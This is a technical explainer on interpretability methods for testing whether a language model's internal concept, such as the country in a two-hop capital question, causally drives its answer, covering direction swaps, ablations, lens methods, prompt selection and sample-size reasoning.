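# Testing whether a concept inside a language model drives its factual answers: direction swaps and logit differences

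## What a concept readout shows and what it leaves open

A concept readout is any method for identifying which concept a language model's internal state represents. Interpretability researchers use readouts to find concepts that appear in neither the model's input nor its output. A correct readout still leaves open whether the model uses the concept. To test this, researchers edit the concept's representation while the model runs, for instance by swapping one country for another, and measure whether the model's preference between two answers shifts accordingly.

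A capable model completes the prompt "The capital of the country that contains Lyon is" with "Paris". The prompt never names France, but a readout partway through the computation may return "France". The model may have gone from Lyon to France and then from France to Paris. It could also have linked Lyon directly to Paris and represented the country without using it to get the answer.

### From prompt to answer

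A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep one vector, usually several thousand numbers long, at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. It starts out encoding little more than the token's identity, and a stack of layers then updates it, one layer after another. Within a layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a second component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately.

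The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. It multiplies the final residual-stream vector at that token by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The model can produce that next token only from the last token's state, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) notes. So whatever the model works out at the position of "Lyon" can affect the answer only if attention in some later layer carries it forward. The logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", measures the model's preference for Paris over Rome.

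A direction is a vector, in the same space as the residual stream, that researchers take to represent one concept. They use how far a state extends along the "France" direction as a measure of how much France is in it. The architecture doesn't guarantee that such directions exist. The assumption that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces its empirical support to experiments that edit representations and observe the effect.

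There are two main kinds of readout. A probe is a small classifier trained on states with known labels, such as the states of many city prompts labelled by country. A lens needs no labels and turns a state into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the unembedding early, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives each vocabulary token a direction based on its average effect on later output. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer, applies both lenses to a small open model with 34 layers and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29, while the J-lens already shows "spiders" at layer 21. However, the tokens a lens returns can be ambiguous. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photo", which might stand for photoperiodism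 or for some other word. "Georgia" would be similarly ambiguous in a test about countries.

The Lyon prompt is a two-hop question because it chains two facts, (Lyon, country, France) and (France, capital, Paris). France is the bridge concept, the unstated link between the two facts. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) distinguishes the two-hop question from its two one-hop parts. The first-hop question asks for the bridge ("Lyon is in the country of"), and the second-hop question supplies it ("The capital of France is"). A model can answer both one-hop questions correctly and still get the two-hop question wrong. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a failure rate of about 40% for such cases. Some of the failures it examines look like shortcuts. Asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia,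 LLaMA-2-7B answered Italy, apparently using Chinaglia's nationality instead of going through football to England. A shortcut like this can also produce the right answer, and in that case accuracy does not reveal it.

### Why a correct readout does not show use

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this kind of readout to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The Lyon prompt could produce such a readout in several ways.

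A model may represent France at the word "Lyon" without using that representation to answer the prompt. Lyon's country matters to a great deal of text about the city, so training could well produce the representation whatever the prompt asks. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a clear example with languages. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, along with one of several tasks, and the J-lens showed the language's name at similar rates in all the tasks. They then swapped the model's representation of Spanish for that of French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used its representation of Spanish only to name the author,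 even though "Spanish" was equally readable in both tasks.

A readout may also be picking up the input. The word "Lyon" determines the country, so a probe can learn during its own training which city names go with which country. It will then infer "France" from a state that contains only a trace of "Lyon". Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, compared prompts that differ in a single token and found a trace of every varied token at the end of the prompt. Even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a trace, and in one model a probe on such matched prompts identified the word 99 to 100% of the time.

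Or the country may be readable at a position that the model doesn't use for its answer. With prompts very similar to the Lyon one, Merin found that the country was readable at the last token, but the model used it at the city's token instead.

A concept can be present even when a readout fails to find it. Using matched prompts, Merin read a digit from the question at the last token with an average accuracy of 79 to 88% in three of four models. An ordinary probe, which reads one prompt at a time, identified the same digit with 12 to 27% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%.

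How much a model uses the information a probe can read from it seems to vary a good deal. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a network that solves Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many task variables, yet removing the probes' directions changed performance about as little as removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more mixed result from splitting a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features and removing them in groups. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe had therefore found something the model used, along with much that it did not, and the two could not be separated using the geometry of the probe's weights.

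### What mediation predicts

The mediation hypothesis is that the input affects the answer through the model's representation of a concept. For example, Lyon leads to France, and France leads to Paris. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) derives a testable prediction from this hypothesis for a prompt about Texas. If the answer depends on the model's representation of the state, replacing that representation with another state's should produce the other state's capital.

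For the Lyon prompt, this predicts that exchanging France for Italy in the residual stream should reduce the logit difference between Paris and Rome, perhaps far enough for Rome to score higher. Exchanging France for Japan should instead raise the score of Tokyo, with little gain for Rome. This specificity matters because an edit that merely damages the state can also lower the score of "Paris", but there is no reason to expect damage to favour the capital of the country swapped in. Swaps of unrelated concepts, such as spider for ant or one colour for another, should leave the preference for Paris over Rome roughly unchanged.

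If the model's representation of France is only a by-product, or sits somewhere that the computation of the answer doesn't use, swapping it won't change the answer. A badly chosen direction or too weak an edit would also leave the answer unchanged. Merin argues that such a null result is informative only alongside a positive control, an intervention known to work in the same setting. A successful swap can also be ambiguous. If the supposed France direction mostly reflects "Lyon", the edit may in effect have turned Lyon into Milan, and a model with a direct link from Milan to Rome would answer "Rome" without using a country as an intermediate step.

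### Presence, sufficiency and dependence

The claim that a model "uses" France can mean several things, each of which requires different evidence. The weakest version is that the concept is present, that is, the model's state carries information about the country. A readout can support this version if it stays accurate on prompts that were not used to build it.

A stronger claim is that the representation is sufficient to redirect the answer, so that replacing France with Italy changes the model's answer to Rome. Only a swap or similar replacement can show this.

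The claim that the unedited model answers "Paris" because it represents France needs separate evidence. The natural test is ablation, which removes the direction's contribution from the model's state during the run. If the model still prefers Paris, either it has another way to reach that answer or the ablation left part of the representation in place.

Editing a representation could change a model's answer even if the model doesn't need that representation to answer, and the J-lens work seems to contain an example. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the representation of France for that of China in the one-hop prompt "the capital of France is", the answer became Beijing. But they also list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-lens representations. Together, these results suggest that one-hop recall can follow an edited representation it doesn't need, though they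 come from different experiments. A two-hop prompt that leads from Lyon through France to Paris could behave the same way if the model also has a direct link from Lyon to Paris.

Conversely, removing France might reduce Paris's lead while installing Italy fails to produce Rome. This could happen if, for instance, the model uses several directions for the country and the swap changed only one.

### History of the approach

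Modern doubts about probing took shape in 2020, in work on much smaller networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the encoders' representations with around 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to just over 60% with random initial vectors. In an artificial version of the task, they scattered a letter through the training strings as noise, and a probe could detect that too.

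That shows a network can encode information it doesn't need. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, an early transformer that predicts words in context, and measured how its word predictions changed. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this until no new probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Before the removal, probes located the starts and ends of phrases with 83 to 85% accuracy, against about 59% for always guessing the most common label. After this information was removed, BERT's word prediction accuracy was just over 94%, slightly higher than before, but removing information about fine-grained parts of speech cut it from 94% to 12%.

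The researchers also deleted equal numbers of random directions. This comparison was needed because, for parts of speech, the random deletions alone lowered accuracy to 56%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not predict importance. The null result for phrase boundaries has a slight exception, since removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point when BERT had to predict hidden words.

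Li and colleagues brought removal to two-hop questions. Using the logit lens at the last token of the prompt, they found that the bridge concept peaked in the middle layers, before the answer did. They then edited the state so that the lens no longer showed the bridge. With $h$ for the state, $W_U$ for the unembedding and $v = hW_U$ for the logits the lens reads off, they built a target $v^{*}$ in which the bridge's tokens drop to the lowest logit in the vocabulary and all other tokens keep theirs, and set

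$$h^{*} = h + (v^{*} - v)\,W_U^{\top}\,(W_U W_U^{\top})^{-1}.$$

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the state has dimensions, so in general no edit can satisfy all these constraints at once, and the formula gives the edit that comes closest. In LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, the edit lowered the probability of the right answer at layers 15 to 20, while the same edit on random tokens had almost no effect. This is evidence that the answer depends on the bridge. The experiment didn't replace the bridge with another one, so it didn't test whether doing so would redirect the answer. The "patching" in the paper's title is a separate procedure that edits the weights of attention modules to correct wrong answers.

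A year later, Lindsey and colleagues made the replacement while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They decomposed the model's activity into features, units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and found a group for Texas. They took the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California one, the model answered "Sacramento".

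Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route, so even here the swap does not establish that the answer depends on Texas alone. The edit was also strong. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, and replacements that were not US states sometimes needed a larger edit. They presented the case as an existence proof, and estimated that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

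The J-lens paper of July 2026 began running the swap in bulk. Gurnee and colleagues first checked that the intermediate concept appeared in the lens, then exchanged the amounts of two J-lens directions and left the rest of the state unchanged. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping spider for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, drawing the replacement at random from the same category, and the swap succeeded in more than half the trials on each of three Claude models. In an invited commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

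Researchers disagree about how useful the J-lens is for editing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls J-lens directions a useful medium for intervention and finds this use largely absent from the logit lens, which is slightly unfair to Li and colleagues. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the Italian model Minerva-7B, concludes that the J-lens is mainly good for reading, even though its intervention produced 11 corrections, while a random direction or an unrelated token produced none. Others have tried the country swap on models that take images. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model is shown a Canadian flag and asked to name the administrative division containing the capital. It answers "Ottawa, Ontario", but after an edit to the country it answers "Athens, Attica". The same kind of edit failed when the question asked for the code of an airport serving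 the capital.

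## Choosing the facts, prompts and answer pairs

The Canadian flag edit redirected the answer to one question about a country but not the answer to another, so the outcome of a swap can depend on which facts the test uses. Researchers need to choose those facts before they edit anything, because after seeing the results they can easily find reasons to drop the items that failed.

### Naming the country or implying it

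The prompt "The capital of France is" names the country, while the Lyon prompt only implies it. Prompts that name the country are good for checking the tools. The model doesn't have to infer the country, so a failed swap suggests that the direction is poor or the edit is too weak.

Using several prompts about the same concept can also show whether one direction works across different questions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same country swap to prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, then ran similar swaps for months, animals and number words, with four questions per category. The new concept's answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. The swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

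But a prompt that names the country can't show that the model infers a country nobody mentioned. Swapping the France direction for the China direction in "the capital of France is" may amount to changing a word in the question. To test mediation, the prompt has to leave the country unnamed, as in the same paper's 50 two-hop prompts, where swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The two sets of prompts cover different concepts, so these figures don't show which kind is easier to redirect. Running both kinds for the same countries makes sense. If the France-to-Italy swap works when the prompt says "France" and fails when it says "Lyon", the direction itself is probably not the cause of the failure.

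### Which items to keep

The model must be able to answer each hop correctly on its own, or there is no chain to test. Merin checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, before fitting any directions. The model correctly named the capitals of all 25 countries and placed 97% of 1,083 cities from Wikidata in the right country. Merin then put three worked examples in front of the full prompt, "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model answered correctly for 98% of the cities, and for 99.5% of those whose country it had named correctly. The examples came from countries outside the 25, so the prompt never contained a capital that could be an answer.

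The full prompt needs its own check, because a model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. It learned every fact individually, and could chain two facts in new combinations if the second had appeared as a second hop during training. If the second fact had only appeared by itself, accuracy stayed near chance. The early layers still formed the bridge concept correctly, but the later layers had not learned to look up the second fact from it. On such an item, a readout would find the right bridge, but swapping it would have no effect.

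Something similar happens in Qwen2.5-7B on other subjects. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) used 1,302 works whose authors the model could name. When the prompt asked for the author directly, the logit lens ranked the author among its top ten tokens for 78% of the works. When the prompt was "The person who wrote" the work "died in", the lens ranked the author that high at the bridge position for at most 0.1% of the works at any layer from 8 to 26. The model answered only 27% of 758 questions of this kind correctly. Country capitals are an unusually easy case, and a successful country swap is weak evidence about chains through authors.

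The logit difference compares single tokens, so the source and target answers must start with different tokens. San José and San Salvador may both start with a "San" token, which would make their logit difference zero regardless of the model's answer. All 25 of Merin's capitals have distinct first tokens, and scoring only the first token agreed with scoring the whole continuation 99.5% of the time.

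A few names cause trouble of their own:

- Mexico City starts with the name of its country. Adding a "Mexico" direction could raise the score of the answer's first token directly, with no capital lookup involved.
- If the city in the prompt is already the capital, the model can simply copy it.
- Valencia is a city in both Spain and Venezuela. Merin dropped every city name that appeared in two countries.
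- New Zealand is at least two words, and the J-lens has one direction per token. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that "black" could belong to "black hole" or "black coffee", and they build directions for whole phrases instead. Without such a method, it is simpler to stick to countries whose names are single tokens.

The source and target should also belong to the same category. France and Italy both have capitals, so the second hop still predicts a specific answer after the swap, whereas swapping France for "spider" predicts no capital. Picking the target at random within the category, as Gurnee and colleagues did, prevents researchers from choosing the targets most likely to work.

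### Shortcuts from city to capital

A model could plausibly link Lyon directly to Paris because the two names often appear together in text. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes research on editing models' factual knowledge that traced many failures to "shortcut neurons", which directly link the first and last entities in a chain.

In a swap test, a shortcut is more likely to hide an effect than to produce a false one. If the direct link keeps supplying "Paris" after the swap replaces France with Italy, the answer may not change even though the model was also using the country. The exception, described earlier, is when the France direction mostly reflects "Lyon".

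Efforts to build tests without shortcuts go back to 2024, when Sohee Yang and colleagues published a set of two-hop questions called TwoHopFact. They then set out what a shortcut-free evaluation would require. One question in this line of work is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson is American and the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles, so a model that associates her with the United States can still take a shortcut and answer correctly without working out the year.

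*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that could not have appeared together anywhere. The models failed to chain two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other real. This suggests a clean version of the capital test, in which researchers teach the model that a fictional person was born in France, then ask it for the capital of that person's birth country.

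Natural questions have become more practical as models have improved. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions that join unrelated subjects, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, which was better than the newer Opus 4.5. By September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* had reported a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The version on the forum LessWrong leaves out the answers to its questions so that future models won't train on them, because a model that has memorized an answer can give it without working through the intermediate steps.

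For ordinary city prompts, some checks take less work. *Bridge Routing Heads* removes part of the question and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. One version drops the subject, leaving "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of?", and another drops the first relation, leaving "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?" If the model still answers "Ottawa", its answer didn't depend on the missing part. The second version is harder to interpret with cities, because a model that completes "The capital of Lyon is" with "Paris" may be using a direct link between the two cities or may be treating the question as one about Lyon's country.

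*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* instead replaced the subject with one that has a different bridge. The model still gave the original answer on 7.9% of the questions. Excluding those questions barely changed the study's main result. Accuracy rose from 74% to 88% without them and from 75% to 89% on the full set. This check catches answers that come from the wording of the question or from a default guess. It would miss the shortcut that matters most here, in which the model has separate direct links from Lyon to Paris and from Milan to Rome.

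No check on the output settles the matter, so it is better to record which items look suspicious and compare them with the rest after the swap than to trust every item that passes. It also helps to use people as subjects, because a person's name is less likely than a city's to have a direct link to a capital. Merin also asked for the capital of the country where a person was born, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 86% of 122 such questions correctly.

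### Puzzles that never mention a country

The phrase "the country where" in Merin's prompt identifies the intermediate step. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) removed that hint by using lists of pairs, such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". The model has to infer from the examples that the next word is "Ottawa". They collected at least ten cities, ten universities and ten landmarks for each of more than 40 countries, and asked for either the capital or the telephone calling code.

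Because the prompts called for two kinds of answer, the researchers could test whether the model identifies the country as a separate step. For example, one prompt might pair cities with calling codes and end with Oshawa, while another pairs cities with capitals and ends with Florence. The researchers ran the first prompt and recorded the output of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, at the last token. They then inserted that output into the run on the second prompt. If the heads carry the country, the model should answer "Ottawa", even though the first prompt calls for Canada's calling code and the second calls for Rome.

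The results in Gemma-2-27B supported the prediction. With universities and calling codes on one side and cities and capitals on the other, replacing the output of a single pair of heads put the predicted capital among the top ten tokens at least 73% of the time, and first more than 40% of the time. Without the edit, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

One objection is that a model reading about Oshawa may already carry "Ottawa" in its internal state, even when the prompt asks for a calling code, and the heads only pass it along. Hong and colleagues found that the unedited model gave almost no probability to the wrong kind of answer. This makes the objection less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because a state in the middle of the network could carry "Ottawa" without making it a likely output.

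With only two examples, the same heads had little effect on the answer, even though their output already distinguished countries to some extent, but with 20 the effect was strong. A researcher who tried only two examples might have concluded that the model doesn't use the country, so researchers need to choose the format by accuracy alone, before they begin the edits.

### One item worked through

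The table shows a complete item in Merin's wording. The partner prompt provides the target country and its answer, and also allows the test to run in the opposite direction.

| | Source prompt | Partner prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | The capital of the country where the city of Lyon is located is | The capital of the country where the city of Milan is located is |
| First hop | Lyon → France | Milan → Italy |
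| Second hop | France → Paris | Italy → Rome |
| Unedited answer | Paris | Rome |
| Edit | Replace France with Italy | Replace Italy with France |
| Predicted answer | Rome | Paris |

For the source prompt, the written prediction might read: "Replacing France with Italy will lower the Paris logit minus the Rome logit, and Rome will overtake Paris. Replacing France with Japan will favour Tokyo instead." Researchers should also state the layer, position and strength of the edit, which they choose using other items. They can add that swapping in a partner from the same country, such as Marseille, should leave "Paris" as the answer.

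The prediction for the whole set also needs a threshold, and Merin registered one in advance. The country counted as used if the edit produced the partner's answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random edit did, with the whole confidence interval for the difference above zero. It counted as unused if the upper end of the interval was below 2 points, and anything else was unclear.

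### What filtering on correct answers leaves out

Keeping only the items that a model answers correctly makes the logit difference easier to interpret, since the model starts with a clear preference for the swap to overturn. It also limits the claim to questions the model can already answer. Merin kept 1,038 of 1,083 cities after this filtering. But the small Gemma-2-2B answered just 26% of Hong and colleagues' university-to-capital puzzles correctly, so the same filter would discard most of the set, and a successful swap on the rest would not show how the model usually handles such puzzles.

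Filtering may also favour facts that the model can answer by a shortcut, because the cities it gets right are likely to be the famous ones, which appear most often alongside their capitals.

The discarded items may still involve the bridge. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) built 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country, and included the ones the model got wrong. Suppressing the features for the state or country lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had answered correctly. So a wrong answer doesn't mean the model didn't use the state or country. It is worth running the swap on the failures as a separate group and reporting how many items each filter removed.

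### How many countries, cities and pairs

Fifty independent trials give a rough estimate of the success rate at best. A rate of 54%, like Haiku 4.5's, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 67%.

Adding cities helps less than it seems to, because pairs that share a country aren't independent. If the direction for France is poor, Lyon, Nantes and Marseille may fail together. Merin's edit at the city's token succeeded in 79% of 1,038 pairs, with an interval from 73 to 84%. This interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the pairs were independent, so the 1,038 pairs give about as much information as roughly 260 independent ones.

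A standard formula shows what to do about it. With $n$ pairs in total, $m$ pairs per country and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of pairs from the same country, the effective number of independent pairs is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Merin's figures imply a $\rho$ of about 0.07. At that value, 25 countries with 10 cities each give about as much information as 150 independent pairs. Increasing this to 100 cities per country only raises the equivalent to about 300. Fifty countries with 10 cities each also give about 300, but with 500 pairs instead of 2,500. The formula overestimates these equivalents because pairs can share a target country as well as a source country. $\rho$ will also differ between models and edits.

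Countries are therefore in short supply, and the filters on names and first tokens quickly reduce the number available. A sensible starting point is about ten cities from every country that passes, with each country used as the target about as often as it is used as the source.

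## Finding a direction for the concept

Once the prompts are ready, the test needs a vector for "France" and another for "Italy" at the layer where the edit will happen. Researchers can compute these vectors in several ways, and the results can point in quite different directions. Some methods work backwards from the model's output, while others start from examples of the model's internal states in which the country is present.

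| Method | What it needs | What determines the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's weights | The row for "France" in the output matrix |
| Tuned lens | Unlabelled text | Training to predict the model's output |
| J-lens | Unlabelled text | Average effect on the model's later output |
| Difference of means | Prompts labelled by country | Average state for France, compared with other countries |
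| Probe | Prompts labelled by country | Training to tell the countries apart |
| Distributed alignment search | Pairs of prompts with known answers | Training to make an edit change the answer |

### Starting from the output

The simplest direction comes from the unembedding, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of "France" is the dot product of the final state with the row $u_{\text{France}}$. The logit lens uses this row as its direction for France at every layer.

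Two details are easy to get wrong. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "France" with and without a leading space, and the one with the space appears mid-sentence. Models also normalize the final state before the unembedding, usually rescaling each coordinate by a learned amount. Gong and colleagues include this rescaling in their directions, while others use the unembedding row alone.

The logit lens needs no data or fitting, but it assumes that a middle layer represents France along the same direction as the final layer. Nothing in the architecture requires this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that states drift further apart the more layers separate them. The same evidence shows that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

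The tuned lens is meant to correct for the drift. Researchers train a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, so that applying the unembedding to $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ reproduces the model's output as closely as possible. The direction for France is then $A_\ell^{\top}u_{\text{France}}$.

The tuned lens's training rewards predicting the answer early. If states containing "France" and "capital" usually lead to "Paris", the lens can learn to output "Paris" before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues found this with a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the sun. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, with "Mars" appearing only at lower ranks in some layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the matrix $A_\ell$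 had almost no effect, and nearly all the improvement in prediction came from the offset, which is the same for every input. Directions depend on the matrix and not the offset, so at those depths the tuned lens gives much the same directions as the logit lens.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens measures the effect of a small change instead of training a predictor. A small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly shifts the final states at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the $d \times d$ matrix that describes this shift, where $d$ is the length of the residual-stream vector.

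Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. They averaged these over passages, over the positions $t$ of the nudge, and over all positions $t'$ from there onwards. Multiplying the average by the unembedding row gives the direction:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad v_{\text{France}}=J_\ell^{\top}u_{\text{France}}.$$

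Stacked together, these directions are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens.

The averaging matters because the effect of a nudge towards France depends on the text. In the Lyon prompt, it mostly makes the model more likely to output "Paris", because the prompt calls for the country's capital. In another text, it might make "French" or "euro" more likely. Across many texts, these specific effects should partly cancel, leaving a general tendency to produce the word "France" sooner or later.

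Computing the full matrix takes one backward pass per passage for each of the $d$ output dimensions, although researchers can batch these passes. A test on a few dozen countries doesn't need the full matrix. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation on small open models, gets the direction for a single token by sending that token's unembedding row backwards through the network, which takes only one backward pass per batch of text.

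Gurnee and colleagues found that ten passages were enough for the J-lens to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Stopping at the second-to-last layer slightly improved the recovery of intermediate concepts, perhaps because the last layer mostly adjusts the next-token probabilities. Holding the attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobian could also slightly increase the causal effect of the directions.

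The J-lens isn't trained on the capital question, so it can't learn to make a France-to-Italy swap succeed. But its definition introduces a different bias, because it finds the direction that makes the model more likely to write "France". That direction may be only part of what the model uses to look up a capital. It may also include part of the direction for "Paris", since texts that lead to one word often lead to the other.

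Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the averaging favours. For a nudge $v$ of length one, they split the size of the averaged effect into three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect in individual cases, $\rho_\tau$ is how steady the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ is how consistent it is across contexts. The last two lie between 0 and 1. A document's topic, for example, scores high on steadiness, while the type of the current word does not. The strongest J-lens directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors in four open models.

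This helps with countries, which often stay relevant for several sentences. However, if a model had a special representation of the country that it used only when someone asked for a capital, that representation's effect would vary a lot between contexts, and the J-lens would mostly average it away. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction can rank highly while accounting for almost none of the variation in the model's states.

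*How to track your tangent space* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A Jacobian measures the response to nudges in every direction, including directions in which the model's states never vary. The paper proves that two networks could behave identically on every state that occurs in practice and still have different averaged Jacobians. It proposes restricting the average to directions in which real states vary. It is unclear how much this matters for a country direction, but a swap that produces an unusual state would be most affected.

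### Early layers and the R-lens

The J-lens gives mostly uninterpretable readings in roughly the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether those layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or whether the J-lens can't read them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) supports the second explanation. The J-lens replaces a nonlinear network with a linear map, and it uses the average of local slopes in place of the best overall slope. The errors from both approximations grow with the number of layers the map covers.

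Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, suspected that errors were building up as the gradient travelled back through the layers. They kept the J-lens procedure but changed how the gradient passes through three operations:

- Normalization divides a state by a measure of its size. The R-lens treats this divisor as a constant.
- The activation function in many MLPs multiplies its input $z$ by a factor that depends on $z$. The R-lens treats this factor as a constant too.
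- Many MLPs multiply two branches together. An ordinary gradient gives each branch full credit for the product, which counts it twice, so the R-lens gives each branch half.

These rules change the backward pass but leave the forward pass exactly the same, so the two lenses differ only in their gradients (*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release of fitted lenses).

The change made a large difference on some prompts very similar to the running example. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. At the word "Verona", around layer 5, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first and the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

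Blank and colleagues conclude that early layers clearly contain such concepts. Their ablations are stronger evidence than reading "Italy" from "Verona" at layer 5, where the lens may only be picking up the name. On 30 two-hop questions, they removed the intermediate's direction at the second-to-last token and had the model answer each question eight times. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction on nearly all the models. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks), and only when the ablation was limited to the first half of the layers. The R-lens also had no advantage as a readout on the smallest models of either kind. The R-lens is most worth trying when the edit has to happen early, for example at the city's token.

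### Starting from labelled states

A direction can also come from examples. Researchers run the model on several prompts that imply France, record the state at a chosen position and layer, and average the results to get $\mu_{\text{France}}$. After doing the same for the other countries, they subtract the overall average:

$$m_{\text{France}}=\mu_{\text{France}}-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mu_c,$$

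where $C$ is the number of countries. This is the difference of means. It requires labelled prompts but no training, and it doesn't use the model's output at all.

The weakness of this method is that a mean includes whatever its prompts have in common. Subtracting the overall average removes what the prompts for all countries share, such as the wording of the question, but not what only the prompts about France share. If all the prompts about France ask for its capital, then "Paris" is present whenever "France" is, and $m_{\text{France}}$ may contain both. A swap from France to Italy along this direction could then insert "Rome" directly, without the model looking up Italy's capital.

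Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this by varying the prompts. To build a direction for an unspoken intermediate, they implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. For France, some prompts might mention Lyon and others croissants, and they might ask about the language, the currency or the continent, so that no single clue or answer appears in all of them. In other experiments, they used the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. This method is quicker, but the resulting direction may partly represent the word "France" in the prompt.

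A linear probe is trained on the same labelled states, usually by logistic regression. It estimates the probability that a state involves France as

$$p(\text{France}\mid h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights, and $w$ serves as the direction.

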